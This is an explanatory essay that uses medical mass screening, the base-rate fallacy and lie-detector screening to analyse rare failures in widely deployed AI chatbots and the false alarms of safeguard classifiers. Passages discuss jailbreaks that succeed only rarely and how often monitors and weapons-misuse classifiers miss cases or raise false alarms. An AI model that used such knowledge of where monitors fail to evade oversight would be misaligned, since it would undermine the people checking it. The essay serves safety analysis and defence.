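# What Mass Screening Programs Teach About Rare Failures in Massively Deployed AI

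## What is mass screening, and why compare deployed AI with it?

Mass screening means testing a whole population to find the few people who have a problem. Hospitals test newborns for hearing loss, health services invite women in their fifties and sixties for mammograms, and airports X-ray every passenger's bag. These people get the test because they belong to the population, not because of a symptom or a suspicion, and for nearly all of them the correct result is negative.

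The modern medical version dates from 1968, when Wilson and Jungner set out its principles for the World Health Organization (WHO). They described a quick test that separates apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. They stressed that a doctor still has to examine anyone who tests positive, because the result is not a diagnosis. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for health officials in Europe, compares screening to a sieve. WHO distinguishes screening from early diagnosis, the quick detection of illness in people who already have symptoms. Early diagnosis takes far fewer resources than screening because far fewer people have symptoms.

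An AI company does something like following up a symptom when it looks into a user's complaint about a chatbot's answer, and something like screening when it runs an automatic check over every conversation. As in every screening program, the company has to find a handful of real cases among a huge number of harmless ones with an imperfect test. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has compared this to testing for rare diseases.

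### The two-by-two table

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have the condition. The test flags 9 of those 10 and misses one. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Every person then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test positive** | 9 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 108 |
| **Test negative** | 1 (false negative) | 891 (true negatives) | 892 |
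| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

This table gives four measures. The first is the *base rate*, or prevalence, which is the share of people screened who are actually cases, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. That is realistic for a screening program. On WHO's map of breast cancer among women aged 50 to 69, the 2018 figures range from under 683 per 100,000 in some countries to over 1,302 in others.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the test flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate. The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy people whom the test flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. Medical writers more often quote *specificity*, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, here 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the chance that a person who tests positive has the condition, which is what that person wants to know. Here it is 9 out of 108, or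 one in twelve.

A test's sensitivity is calculated from the table's column of sick people and its false positive rate from the column of healthy people, so neither depends on how many people are in each group. Positive predictive value, the chance that a positive result is right, is calculated from the top row, which includes both sick and healthy people, so it changes with the base rate. A positive result from a test that "catches 90% of cases" is therefore not necessarily 90% likely to be right. WHO gives mammography as an example: with the same sensitivity and specificity, a positive mammogram is less likely to mean cancer in a country where fewer women have the disease.

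When cases are rare, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a test is useful. The test in the table gives the right answer for 900 people out of 1,000. Declaring everyone healthy without testing them would be right for 990, but it would miss all 10 cases.

### Volume times failure rate

AI is used on a much larger scale than any clinic. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Public message counts are older. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which summarizes a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that more than 700 million weekly users sent over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or about 25 messages per user per week. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send around 4.3 billion messages a day.

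The real figure may well be higher. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts opened since October 2025 and found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. But new users keep joining, which pulls the average down. A billion a day is a cautious estimate for a large chatbot, and a round number keeps the arithmetic easy.

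The arithmetic needs a unit. An *interaction* here means one exchange with an AI system, a prompt and its reply, or, for an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or sending emails), one action. The *failure rate* is the share of interactions in which the system does something it should not. Then:

expected failures = number of interactions × failure rate

A system that fails once in a million interactions and handles a billion interactions a day fails about a thousand times a day. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, the same rate would have meant 2,500 failures a day, or about 900,000 a year. These figures are averages, so they hold whether failures are spread evenly or clustered, although clustering changes how bad the worst day is.

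Testing before release gives little protection against failures this rare. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, notes that developers might run an evaluation on thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries every day. A trick for getting round a model's safety training could fail in thousands of attempts during testing and then work around the millionth attempt in real use. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending 5,000 messages in under a fifth of a second. If a developer tried 5,000 prompts, typical of real traffic, on a model that fails once in a million, the evaluation would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding even one failure.

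User counts understate how much agents add to the volume, because one request to an agent can set off a long string of actions, each of which can go wrong. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on OpenAI's announcements by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gave more than 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's agent products. That is about 3% of ChatGPT's audience. If each of those users triggered 100 actions a week (a made-up figure, for scale), the total would be 3.5 billion actions, and a one-in-a-million failure rate per action would produce 3,500 failures a week.

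### What "rare" means on a drug label

Drug regulators have had to define "rare" because patients read the word on leaflets. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information for medicines gives a range for each frequency term. The right-hand column below applies those ranges to 1.2 billion people, to show how many each term would cover at ChatGPT's scale.

| Term for a side effect | Share of patients | Same share of 1.2 billion people |
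|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 120 million or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 12 million to 120 million |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1.2 million to 12 million |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 120,000 to 1.2 million |
| Very rare | under 1 in 10,000 | under 120,000 |

The lowest category on the scale is "very rare", which covers a reaction whether it occurs in one patient in 20,000 or one in a billion. Grouping these rates together does little harm for a drug with a few hundred thousand users, but it makes the category close to useless for a product with a billion users.

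People do not understand these words the way regulators define them, and chatbots have been no more accurate. In a study that Vanderbilt Health reported in January 2026, Nicholas Jackson, Jessica Ancker and Katerina Andreadis put patients' questions to four older chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the chatbots gave a number for "rare" at all, it averaged up to 4% of people, forty times the top of the Commission's range. So a developer who calls a failure "rare" without giving a figure tells people very little about how often it happens.

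There is a further trap in carrying the scale over to AI. The Commission counts patients, and not pills. A rate per message looks far smaller than a rate per person, because each person sends so many messages. For choosing a term, the Commission's guideline has companies count the patients who have the reaction over a representative period of use, and it gives one week, three months and one year as examples. Take a chatbot that fails once in a million messages and a user who sends 25 messages a week:

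- over one week, the chance of meeting a failure is 1 in 40,000, which is "very rare";
- over three months it is about 1 in 3,100, which is "rare";
- over a year it is about 1 in 770, which is "uncommon".

The chatbot is the same in every line. At ChatGPT's present size, 1 in 770 is about 1.5 million people a year. (This assumes that failures are spread more or less randomly across users. If the same few people encounter them repeatedly, fewer people are affected.) Any failure rate for an AI system therefore needs a unit, such as per message, per action, or per user per year.

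The Commission also requires companies to classify side effects that they have reason to suspect but have not observed. If none of 3,600 patients had the side effect, the company must label it "rare", because a true rate as high as 1 in 1,200 would be compatible with seeing no cases. By the same rule, the company needs more than 30,000 patients without a case to label it "very rare".

### The system's failures and the screen's errors

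The comparison with screening covers two separate problems, and discussions of AI safety often run them together.

One is the failure rate of the AI system itself, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an agent deletes files it should have left alone. Anthropic's researchers estimated this for particular prompts by having a model answer the same prompt many times and measuring the share of harmful answers. In this problem the AI system is like the drug, its failures are like side effects, and no screening test is involved yet.

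The other problem is errors in detecting trouble. Developers run *safeguard classifiers*, separate AI models that watch another model's inputs, outputs or actions and block or flag some of them, and human reviewers check some of the flags. Classifiers and reviewers each have a sensitivity and a false positive rate, just as a mammogram does. They are often looking for misuse, such as a person asking for help with a weapon, rather than a failure of the AI system. Such a request counts as a case for the classifier to catch even if the model properly refused it.

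Suppose, for example, that somebody describes the safety measures of the chatbot with a billion interactions and a thousand failures a day as "wrong one time in a thousand". If that is the classifier's miss rate, the classifier misses about one failure a day. If it is the classifier's false positive rate, the classifier flags about a million harmless interactions a day, even if the chatbot never fails. If it is the chatbot's own failure rate, there are a million failures a day, and the original figure of a thousand was far too low.

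The two problems are connected when a classifier's job is to catch the system's own failures, because the system's failure rate is then the base rate in the classifier's two-by-two table. A better model fails less often, which helps users but also means that a larger share of the classifier's flags are false alarms. If the classifier also blocks what it flags, the number of failures that still get through is the number of interactions × the failure rate × the miss rate. With a thousand failures a day and a classifier that misses 10% of them, a hundred get through each day. For misuse, the base rate depends on what users try to do, which the developer does not control and which can change within days.

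Screening programs have worked for decades on the questions this raises, including why most alarms are false when cases are rare, what false alarms and unnecessary treatment do to healthy people, and what changes when the people being screened try to evade detection. Somebody has to decide how suspicious an interaction must look before the classifier flags it, and somebody has to check the flags, possibly after hours of seeing only harmless ones. Medicine is a less certain guide to the AI system's own failures, because a rate of one in a million is hard to measure and AI failures may occur many at once, unlike most cases of a disease. Even measuring the rate well doesn't settle how low it should be before anyone deploys the system.

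## Why are most alarms false when the thing sought is rare?

Nearly everyone in a screening program is healthy, and any healthy person can trigger a false alarm. A small error rate among many healthy people therefore produces more false alarms than a high detection rate among a few sick people produces true ones. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, gives the ratio of false alarms to true ones.

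### Bayes' rule

Write p for the base rate, s for the test's sensitivity and f for its false positive rate. A person picked at random can test positive in two ways:

- the person has the condition and the test catches it, which has a probability of p × s;
- the person doesn't have the condition and the test flags them anyway, which has a probability of (1 − p) × f.

The sum of the two is the chance of any positive result. Positive predictive value is the part of that sum that comes from real cases:

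positive predictive value = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is 99% sensitive and 99% specific. The share of people tested who are true positives is p × s = 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000099, and the share who are false positives is (1 − p) × f = 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999. There are 101 false positives for every true positive, so just under 1% of positive results are real.

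Suppose the same test screens a million people, 100 of whom have the condition. It flags 99 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 positive results, 99 are correct, or one in 102.

A positive result from this test is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds that the person has the condition by s / f, which is 99, whatever the odds were beforehand. But if the odds start at 1 to 9,999, that only raises them to 1 to 101.

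| Base rate | Share of alarms that are real (test 99% sensitive, 99% specific) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

Half the alarms are real when the base rate roughly equals the false positive rate, here 1 in 100. For anything much rarer, most alarms are false. Making the test more sensitive hardly helps. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, if the test caught all 100 cases instead of 99, still only 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%.

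### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US government ran into this problem when it used lie detectors to look for spies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The Department of Energy, worried about security at its national laboratories, asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the evidence. The resulting report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), calculates a test's results at two thresholds for an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfection.

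| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |

With the threshold on the right, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but trusting everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9%. An employer also learns very little when someone passes this version, because one in 1,245 of those who pass is a spy, compared with one in 1,000 of all employees.

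The same polygraph produces a far smaller share of false alarms in a criminal investigation. The National Research Council calculated that if half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail the test are guilty, depending on the threshold. The council's false positive index, the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty one, is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when one in two is. Accuracy and threshold also affect the index, but the council found that the base rate matters by far the most. So a police officer who has seen polygraphs work on suspects has learned little about how they would work on a whole staff.

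The real situation was probably worse than the table suggests. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory, and thought accuracy in actual use was almost certainly lower. Spies were also probably rarer than one in 1,000. As a rough guide, the council cited one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history.

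The National Academies review concluded that polygraph screening left the Department of Energy with "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the review, said in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), "National security is too important to be left to such a blunt instrument." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a regulation of October 2006 ended polygraph screening except where there was a specific cause.

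### Rare cases in chatbot traffic

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If those base rates still held for 1.2 billion weekly users, about 840,000 people a week would be in the first group and 1.8 million in the second. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improved and its users' behavior changed.

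(These messages are not failures of the AI system. A failure would be a bad reply to one of them.)

In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. The rare disease in the footnote's comparison affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI estimates the same rate, 0.01%, for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, so the earlier calculation applies here too. If a classifier were 99% sensitive and 99% specific, about one alarm in 102 would be real. In a billion messages, it would flag 99,000 real cases and about 10 million harmless messages. For signs of suicidal thoughts, which are five times as common, about one alarm in 21 would be real.

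A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag more than 1% of all messages, a hundred times the rate that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania, so OpenAI must have used a better method to get its estimates. Either its detector makes far fewer false alarms, people checked the flags, or the company corrected the raw count for the detector's errors.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safeguard classifier that anyone can download. On an English benchmark, its smaller version was less accurate than the 99% example, missing 9.5% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagging 4.3% of the harmless ones. The developers checked the benchmark's labels and found that most of the apparent misses were labeling mistakes. Correcting them lowered the miss rate to 3.1%, but the false positive rate fell only to 3.2%, because 97% of the false alarms were the classifier's errors. At a base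 rate of 1 in 10,000, about one alarm in 480 would be real using the original figures and one in 330 using the corrected ones. The classifier would probably do better on everyday traffic, because benchmarks of this kind often include harmless prompts that look dangerous.

Benchmarks can also make a monitor look good by assuming that cases are common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict a language model's misbehavior, warns about the base-rate fallacy and calculates positive predictive value for an assumed base rate of 8%. That figure is a rate of malicious user requests, used as the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. The paper counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. A monitor that barely met both conditions would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If models misbehaved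 in one interaction in 10,000 instead of one in 12, about one in 370 of its alarms would be real.

### Looking for one exchange in a million

Serious misuse may be much rarer than any of this. Suppose one exchange in a million is a real attempt to get help with a biological weapon, and a classifier catches 90% of such attempts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people from getting weapons information out of its models. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. That figure includes correct flags as well as false ones. But if real attempts are as rare as one in a million, nearly all the flags must be false, so 0.05% is close to the false positive rate.

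A million exchanges would then produce about 500 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 560 would be real. A billion exchanges a day would produce 500,000 false alarms and 900 real ones. For even half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall below one in a million, more than 500 times lower than in the example.

The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which is a guess. If real attempts made up one exchange in 10,000, about 15% of the same classifier's alarms would be real. Without a rough idea of how common misuse is, a developer can't tell from the classifier's error rates how likely an alarm is to be real.

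In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski imagines someone using a language model to search each day's news for a kind of event that happens a few times a decade, so the chance on any given day is about 1 in 1,000. He assumes the model has a 1% chance of missing a real event and a 1% chance of reporting one that didn't happen. On these assumptions, ten out of eleven reported events are false. The 1% comes from a leaderboard on which models summarize short documents, so the error rate for spotting events could be quite different.

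One remedy is to ask the model for its source and check it, but Kucharski argues that anyone tracking a very large number of rare events would need people checking constantly, which would soon use up the time saved. The amount of checking depends on how many kinds of event the model watches for. On his assumptions, a model watching for 1,000 kinds would raise about eleven flags a day, one of them real, and one person could check those eleven articles in a morning. A model watching for 100,000 kinds would raise about a thousand false flags a day, and checking those would take a team.

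### How false alarms add up for one person

A person who uses a chatbot every day goes through its classifiers again and again. If each test has a probability f of a false alarm, the chance of getting through one test without a false alarm is 1 − f. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is 1 − f multiplied by itself n times. So:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^n

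*Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) applies this formula to people who follow US screening guidelines for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases and never get any of them. White and Algeri pooled 116 studies to estimate each test's false positive rate. The estimated chance of at least one false positive in a lifetime was 85.5% for non-smoking women who never become pregnant, and 38.9% for non-smoking men who don't have sex with men and skip prostate tests. The women's figure is higher mainly because they have many mammograms and Pap tests, each with a false positive rate of about 5%.

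The table below applies the formula to a chatbot. The average user sends 25 messages a week, as in mid-2025. The heavy user sends 100 a day, a made-up but plausible figure for somebody who works with a chatbot all day.

| Messages checked | False positive rate 1% | 0.05% | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (average user, one week) | 22% | 1.2% | 0.0025% |
| 100 (heavy user, one day) | 63% | 4.9% | 0.01% |
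| 1,300 (average user, one year) | almost certain | 48% | 0.13% |
| 36,500 (heavy user, one year) | almost certain | almost certain | 3.6% |

If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, the heavy user has an even chance of a false alarm within two weeks and can expect about 18 in a year. To keep this user's yearly risk below 1%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 3.6 million.

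All of this assumes that false alarms are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the next more likely. White and Algeri made the same assumption and acknowledged that some of their assumptions might not hold for everyone. In breast screening, for example, *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* gives the chance of a false positive over ten visits as 45.2% for women with a history of lumps and 17.2% for women without. The cause of one false alarm may still be present at the next test.

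Chatbot users probably differ even more. A toxicologist who asks about lethal doses, or a novelist writing about a poisoning, may trip a classifier every week, while someone who asks for recipes may never trip it. Suppose 1% of users have a false positive rate of 5% and everyone else has a rate of zero. The average rate is still 0.05%, so the total number of false alarms is unchanged. But among users with average usage, 99% have no false alarms in a year and the other 1% have about 65 each. If alarms were independent, 48% of these users would have at least one.

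The formula therefore overestimates how many people have a false alarm and does not show how badly repeated false alarms affect the people who have them. It can still be useful for one person if f is that person's own rate rather than the average for all users. Even then, messages in the same conversation are rarely independent, because a classifier that misclassifies the first message about a crime novel may well misclassify the next twenty.

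### What an alarm sets off

A screen can be useful even if nearly all its alarms are false. In the example of a million people, the 99% test flags 10,098, including 99 of the 100 who have the condition. A doctor with a reliable second test would then have to examine about 102 people to find each case, instead of 10,000. That is well worth doing if the second test is a cheap blood test. But if every positive result led straight to surgery, 9,999 people would be operated on for a condition they didn't have.

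The National Research Council gave the same advice about polygraphs. It said doctors occasionally use imperfect tests to look for very rare conditions, but only when the test is far more accurate than a polygraph or when a better test can check the positive results. The polygraph had no such follow-up test, so the council wanted any agency that insisted on polygraph screening to investigate a failed test in detail before acting against the employee. In its example, investigating 1,606 people to find 8 spies would be slow and expensive, and it would put 1,598 loyal people under suspicion. If the laboratories dismissed all 1,606, they would lose about 200 loyal employees for every spy removed.

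AI companies can likewise match the response to how sure they are. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to safer models, which does little harm to a user whose message the classifier misread. Telling a user's family is more serious. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name someone for the company to notify if the user may be at risk of self-harm. When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and the contact gets a short notice, without any of the chat, only if the reviewers agree that the concern is serious. OpenAI accepts that some notices may not reflect what the user is going through. If the company skipped the review and only one in 21 of the classifier's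 alarms was correct, twenty contacts would get a mistaken warning for every one who got a correct one.

The same applies to blocking. Cunningham and colleagues use a first classifier that takes little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one instead of refusing them. The first classifier can then flag much more traffic, because most of the people it wrongly flags never see a refusal.

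In the weapons example, where one alarm in 560 is real, refusing to answer would annoy 559 people for each real attempt it stopped. Many of them could rephrase the question, and a developer might reasonably accept annoying them to make a biological weapon harder to build. If the developer instead closed the account after every alarm, it would shut out 559 innocent customers for each real offender.

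## What did medical screening learn about false alarms and unnecessary treatment?

For much of the twentieth century, doctors assumed that finding a disease early must be good for the patient, and health services built screening programs on that belief. When researchers later counted deaths, they found that some programs had saved fewer people than expected, or nobody. These programs had also sent thousands of healthy people to surgery. Some of the harm came from false alarms, and the rest came from correctly detecting diseases that would never have hurt the patient.

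### Ten principles, only two of them about the test

*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968) lists ten conditions that a screening program should meet before it starts. The left column below shortens the list as reprinted in *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* (Løberg, Lousdal and colleagues, 2015), and the right column gives the risk of ignoring each condition.

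| Principle | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. The condition is an important health problem | People bear the costs of testing for something that does little harm |
| 2. An accepted treatment exists | Patients learn of the disease sooner and are no better off |
| 3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | People who test positive wait in a queue |
| 4. The disease has a recognizable early stage | The test finds it no sooner than symptoms would |
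| 5. A suitable test exists | Misses and false alarms swamp the program |
| 6. The population accepts the test | People don't turn up |
| 7. Doctors understand how the disease develops | Nobody can tell which early cases will become dangerous |
| 8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Each doctor decides borderline cases by habit |
| 9. The cost is reasonable next to other medical spending | The program takes money from care that would help more |
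| 10. Screening continues over time | A single round misses everyone who falls ill later |

Only two criteria on the list concern the test itself, which must be suitable and acceptable. A test can meet both and still not justify a screening program, because the other criteria depend on the disease, the treatment and the health service.

A rare disease can still be "important" in the sense of the first principle. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, affects roughly one baby in 10,000. Untreated, it causes severe brain damage, but a special diet lets the child develop more or less normally, so a heel-prick test at birth is well worth its false alarms.

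The seventh principle is the hardest to satisfy because doctors usually treat any cancer they find, so they rarely see how a small one would have developed without treatment.

### Why survival rates mislead

A man who will die of cancer at 70 lives three years after diagnosis if symptoms bring him to a doctor at 67. If screening finds the same cancer at 62 and treatment makes no difference, he lives eight years after diagnosis. A hospital that reports five-year survival counts him as a success, although he still dies at 70. Epidemiologists call the extra five years *lead time*, and *lead-time bias* is the mistake of counting them as life gained.

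*Length bias* occurs because screening is more likely to find tumors that stay detectable for longer. Suppose fast and slow tumors are equally common, and a scan can detect the fast ones for six months before symptoms appear and the slow ones for four years. A single round of scans will find eight slow tumors for every fast one. Patients diagnosed through screening will then outlive other patients on average, even if the treatment is useless.

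*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the patient, because the tumor shrinks, never grows, or grows so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. It differs from a false alarm because the cells really are cancerous. The case therefore counts as a true positive and raises the test's positive predictive value. It also raises the survival rate, since the patient was never going to die of the disease. Doctors cannot tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because a woman who had an unnecessary operation looks exactly like one whose life the operation saved.

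Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. The cleanest way is to invite a random half of a large population to screening and count deaths from the disease in both halves, including among people who ignored the invitation. This count doesn't depend on the date of diagnosis, so neither bias can distort it. If the invited half still has more diagnoses many years later, the excess is mostly overdiagnosis.

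### Deaths prevented and cancers overdiagnosed

In 2012 an independent panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot tried to settle a long argument about breast screening in the UK. None of its members had published on the subject before. *Letter in response to "Cherry-picking of evidence"* (Lee and Peters, 2013) summarizes the panel's main findings. Inviting women to mammograms for 20 years cuts their deaths from breast cancer by about 20%, or one death for every 235 women invited. For each death prevented, about three women are overdiagnosed, meaning they are treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. For every 10,000 women invited, screening prevents about 43 deaths and leads to nearly 130 overdiagnoses.

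The panel judged that the benefit outweighed the harm. Lee and Peters, who worked for Australian breast screening services, agreed and quoted a *Lancet* editorial that hoped the review would begin to end the controversy. The controversy continued because estimates of the benefit and harm differ so widely. In their review of the trials, Peter Gøtzsche and Margrethe Nielsen put the harm far above the benefit. Duffy, Tabar and colleagues (2010) reached the opposite conclusion in *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*.

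| Estimate | Deaths prevented per 1,000 women | Women overdiagnosed per 1,000 | Overdiagnosed per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues, English program | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| UK independent panel | 4.3 | about 13 | 3 |
| Løberg and colleagues | 2 to 3 | 15 | 5 to 7.5 |
| Gøtzsche and Nielsen (10 years, others 20) | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

The estimates in the last column range from 0.4 to 10, a 25-fold difference, even after half a century of research that included several randomized trials. A more recent cohort study, *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, reports 1.25 women overdiagnosed per death prevented.

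Some of the disagreement is about how to allow for lead time, and some is only about denominators. Løberg and colleagues showed that one estimate of the number of overdiagnosed cancers in Norway equaled 19.4% of the cancers expected in women aged 50 and over, or 45.5% of those expected between 50 and 69. Changing the denominator also turned a 7.8% fall in deaths into a 16.1% fall. An advocate of screening can therefore make it look better with accurate figures by using a wide denominator for the harm and a narrow one for the benefit.

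False alarms are much easier to count than unnecessary treatment. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 903,495 American women and nearly three million mammograms. It estimated that 56% of women who have a standard digital mammogram every year will get at least one false alarm over ten years, compared with 38% of those who have one every two years. A newer three-dimensional scan lowers these figures to 50% and 36%. Screening half as often therefore reduces the chance of a false alarm more than switching to the newer scan does.

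The chance of a false alarm varies with breast density. Over ten annual three-dimensional scans, a woman in her forties has a 67% chance of a false alarm if her breast tissue is extremely dense and a 31% chance if it is mostly fatty.

For most women a false alarm means another scan and some bad days, but for some the effects last longer. According to Løberg and colleagues, doctors had declared only 64% of women free of cancer six months after a false alarm, and some women waited two years for the all-clear. One study found psychological harm three years later. In Europe, where women usually have fewer mammograms, about 20% have a false alarm over 20 years of screening, and about 3% have a biopsy because of one.

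Prostate cancer screening has a similar balance of benefit and harm, which can take decades to measure. The test measures PSA, a protein that the prostate releases into the blood. In a trial that began in 1993, researchers in eight European countries randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 to be invited to repeated PSA tests or not invited. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and Mansson, 2025) reported the results after a median of 23 years. Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group, and diagnoses were 30% higher. For every 10,000 men invited, screening prevented 22 deaths from prostate cancer and led to around 260 extra diagnoses.

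The same trial looked much worse at first. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that after nine years, doctors had to screen 1,410 men and treat 48 to prevent one death. After 16 years, the trial had prevented one death for every 628 men invited and 18 extra diagnoses. After 23 years, Roobol and colleagues put the figures at 456 men and 12 diagnoses. Prostate cancer grows slowly, so treatment causes harm right away but prevents deaths only many years later. Some of the early extra diagnoses also reflected lead time, meaning that screening had found cancers sooner, and the gap narrowed as the control group caught up. A final judgment after nine years would have underestimated the program's effectiveness by a factor of about three.

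*Overview of Performance Indicators of Prostate Cancer Screening Trials* lists 15,116 biopsies in the trial's screening group and 4,957 cancers found by screening, so about two in three biopsies found no cancer. Surgery and radiotherapy for the cancers found can leave men incontinent or impotent. Many doctors now monitor low-risk tumors with regular tests and treat only those that grow, which prevents much of the harm from overdiagnosis but not the overdiagnosis itself.

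Sceptics of both programs point out that neither has measurably reduced deaths from all causes. For PSA screening, the systematic review *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults* estimated 2.37 more deaths per 1,000 men invited, with an uncertainty range from 4.74 fewer to 11.85 more. That range includes both a net harm and a benefit of 2.2 fewer deaths per 1,000, the size of the reduction in prostate cancer deaths. Even trials with more than 100,000 people are too small to distinguish between the two.

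### More diagnoses, the same number of deaths

Thyroid cancer screening in South Korea brought almost no benefit. The national cancer screening program that the government launched in 1999 didn't include thyroid cancer, but clinics already owned ultrasound machines and offered a neck scan as an extra for $30 to $50. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* covers a 2014 article by Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch, which reported that diagnoses rose 15-fold in about two decades while deaths stayed flat. Nearly all the new cases were small papillary tumors, most of which never cause symptoms.

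Nearly all the patients had treatment. About two thirds had their whole thyroid removed and need replacement hormones for life. Insurance claims for more than 15,000 operations showed that 11% of patients had damage to the glands that control calcium and 2% had a paralyzed vocal cord.

Screening could have saved lives without lowering the death rate if thyroid cancer had become more dangerous by just enough to offset the benefit. Welch thought this implausible, because deaths would have had to stay level throughout a huge rise in cases. A comparison by income also counts against it. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that richer Koreans had more screening, diagnoses and surgical complications than poorer ones. The richer group had fewer cases of lung cancer and stroke, as one would expect of people in better health.

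Diagnoses then fell faster than they had risen. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that they dropped from 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. (The decline had started before the 2014 article, according to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, so the article can't have been its only cause.)

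Kim and colleagues also found that thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 patients a year among those diagnosed in 2013, but 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. In the Korean population as a whole, thyroid cancer deaths kept falling. Much of the rise among patients could come from a change in who was diagnosed. In the boom years, thousands of patients with harmless tumors lowered the death rate, and when doctors stopped looking for those tumors, the remaining patients were sicker on average. The 2018 patients were also followed for two years at most, which gives extra weight to people who were already very ill at diagnosis. Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out that doctors had begun to miss some dangerous cases, and they lacked the data on tumor stage needed to settle the question.

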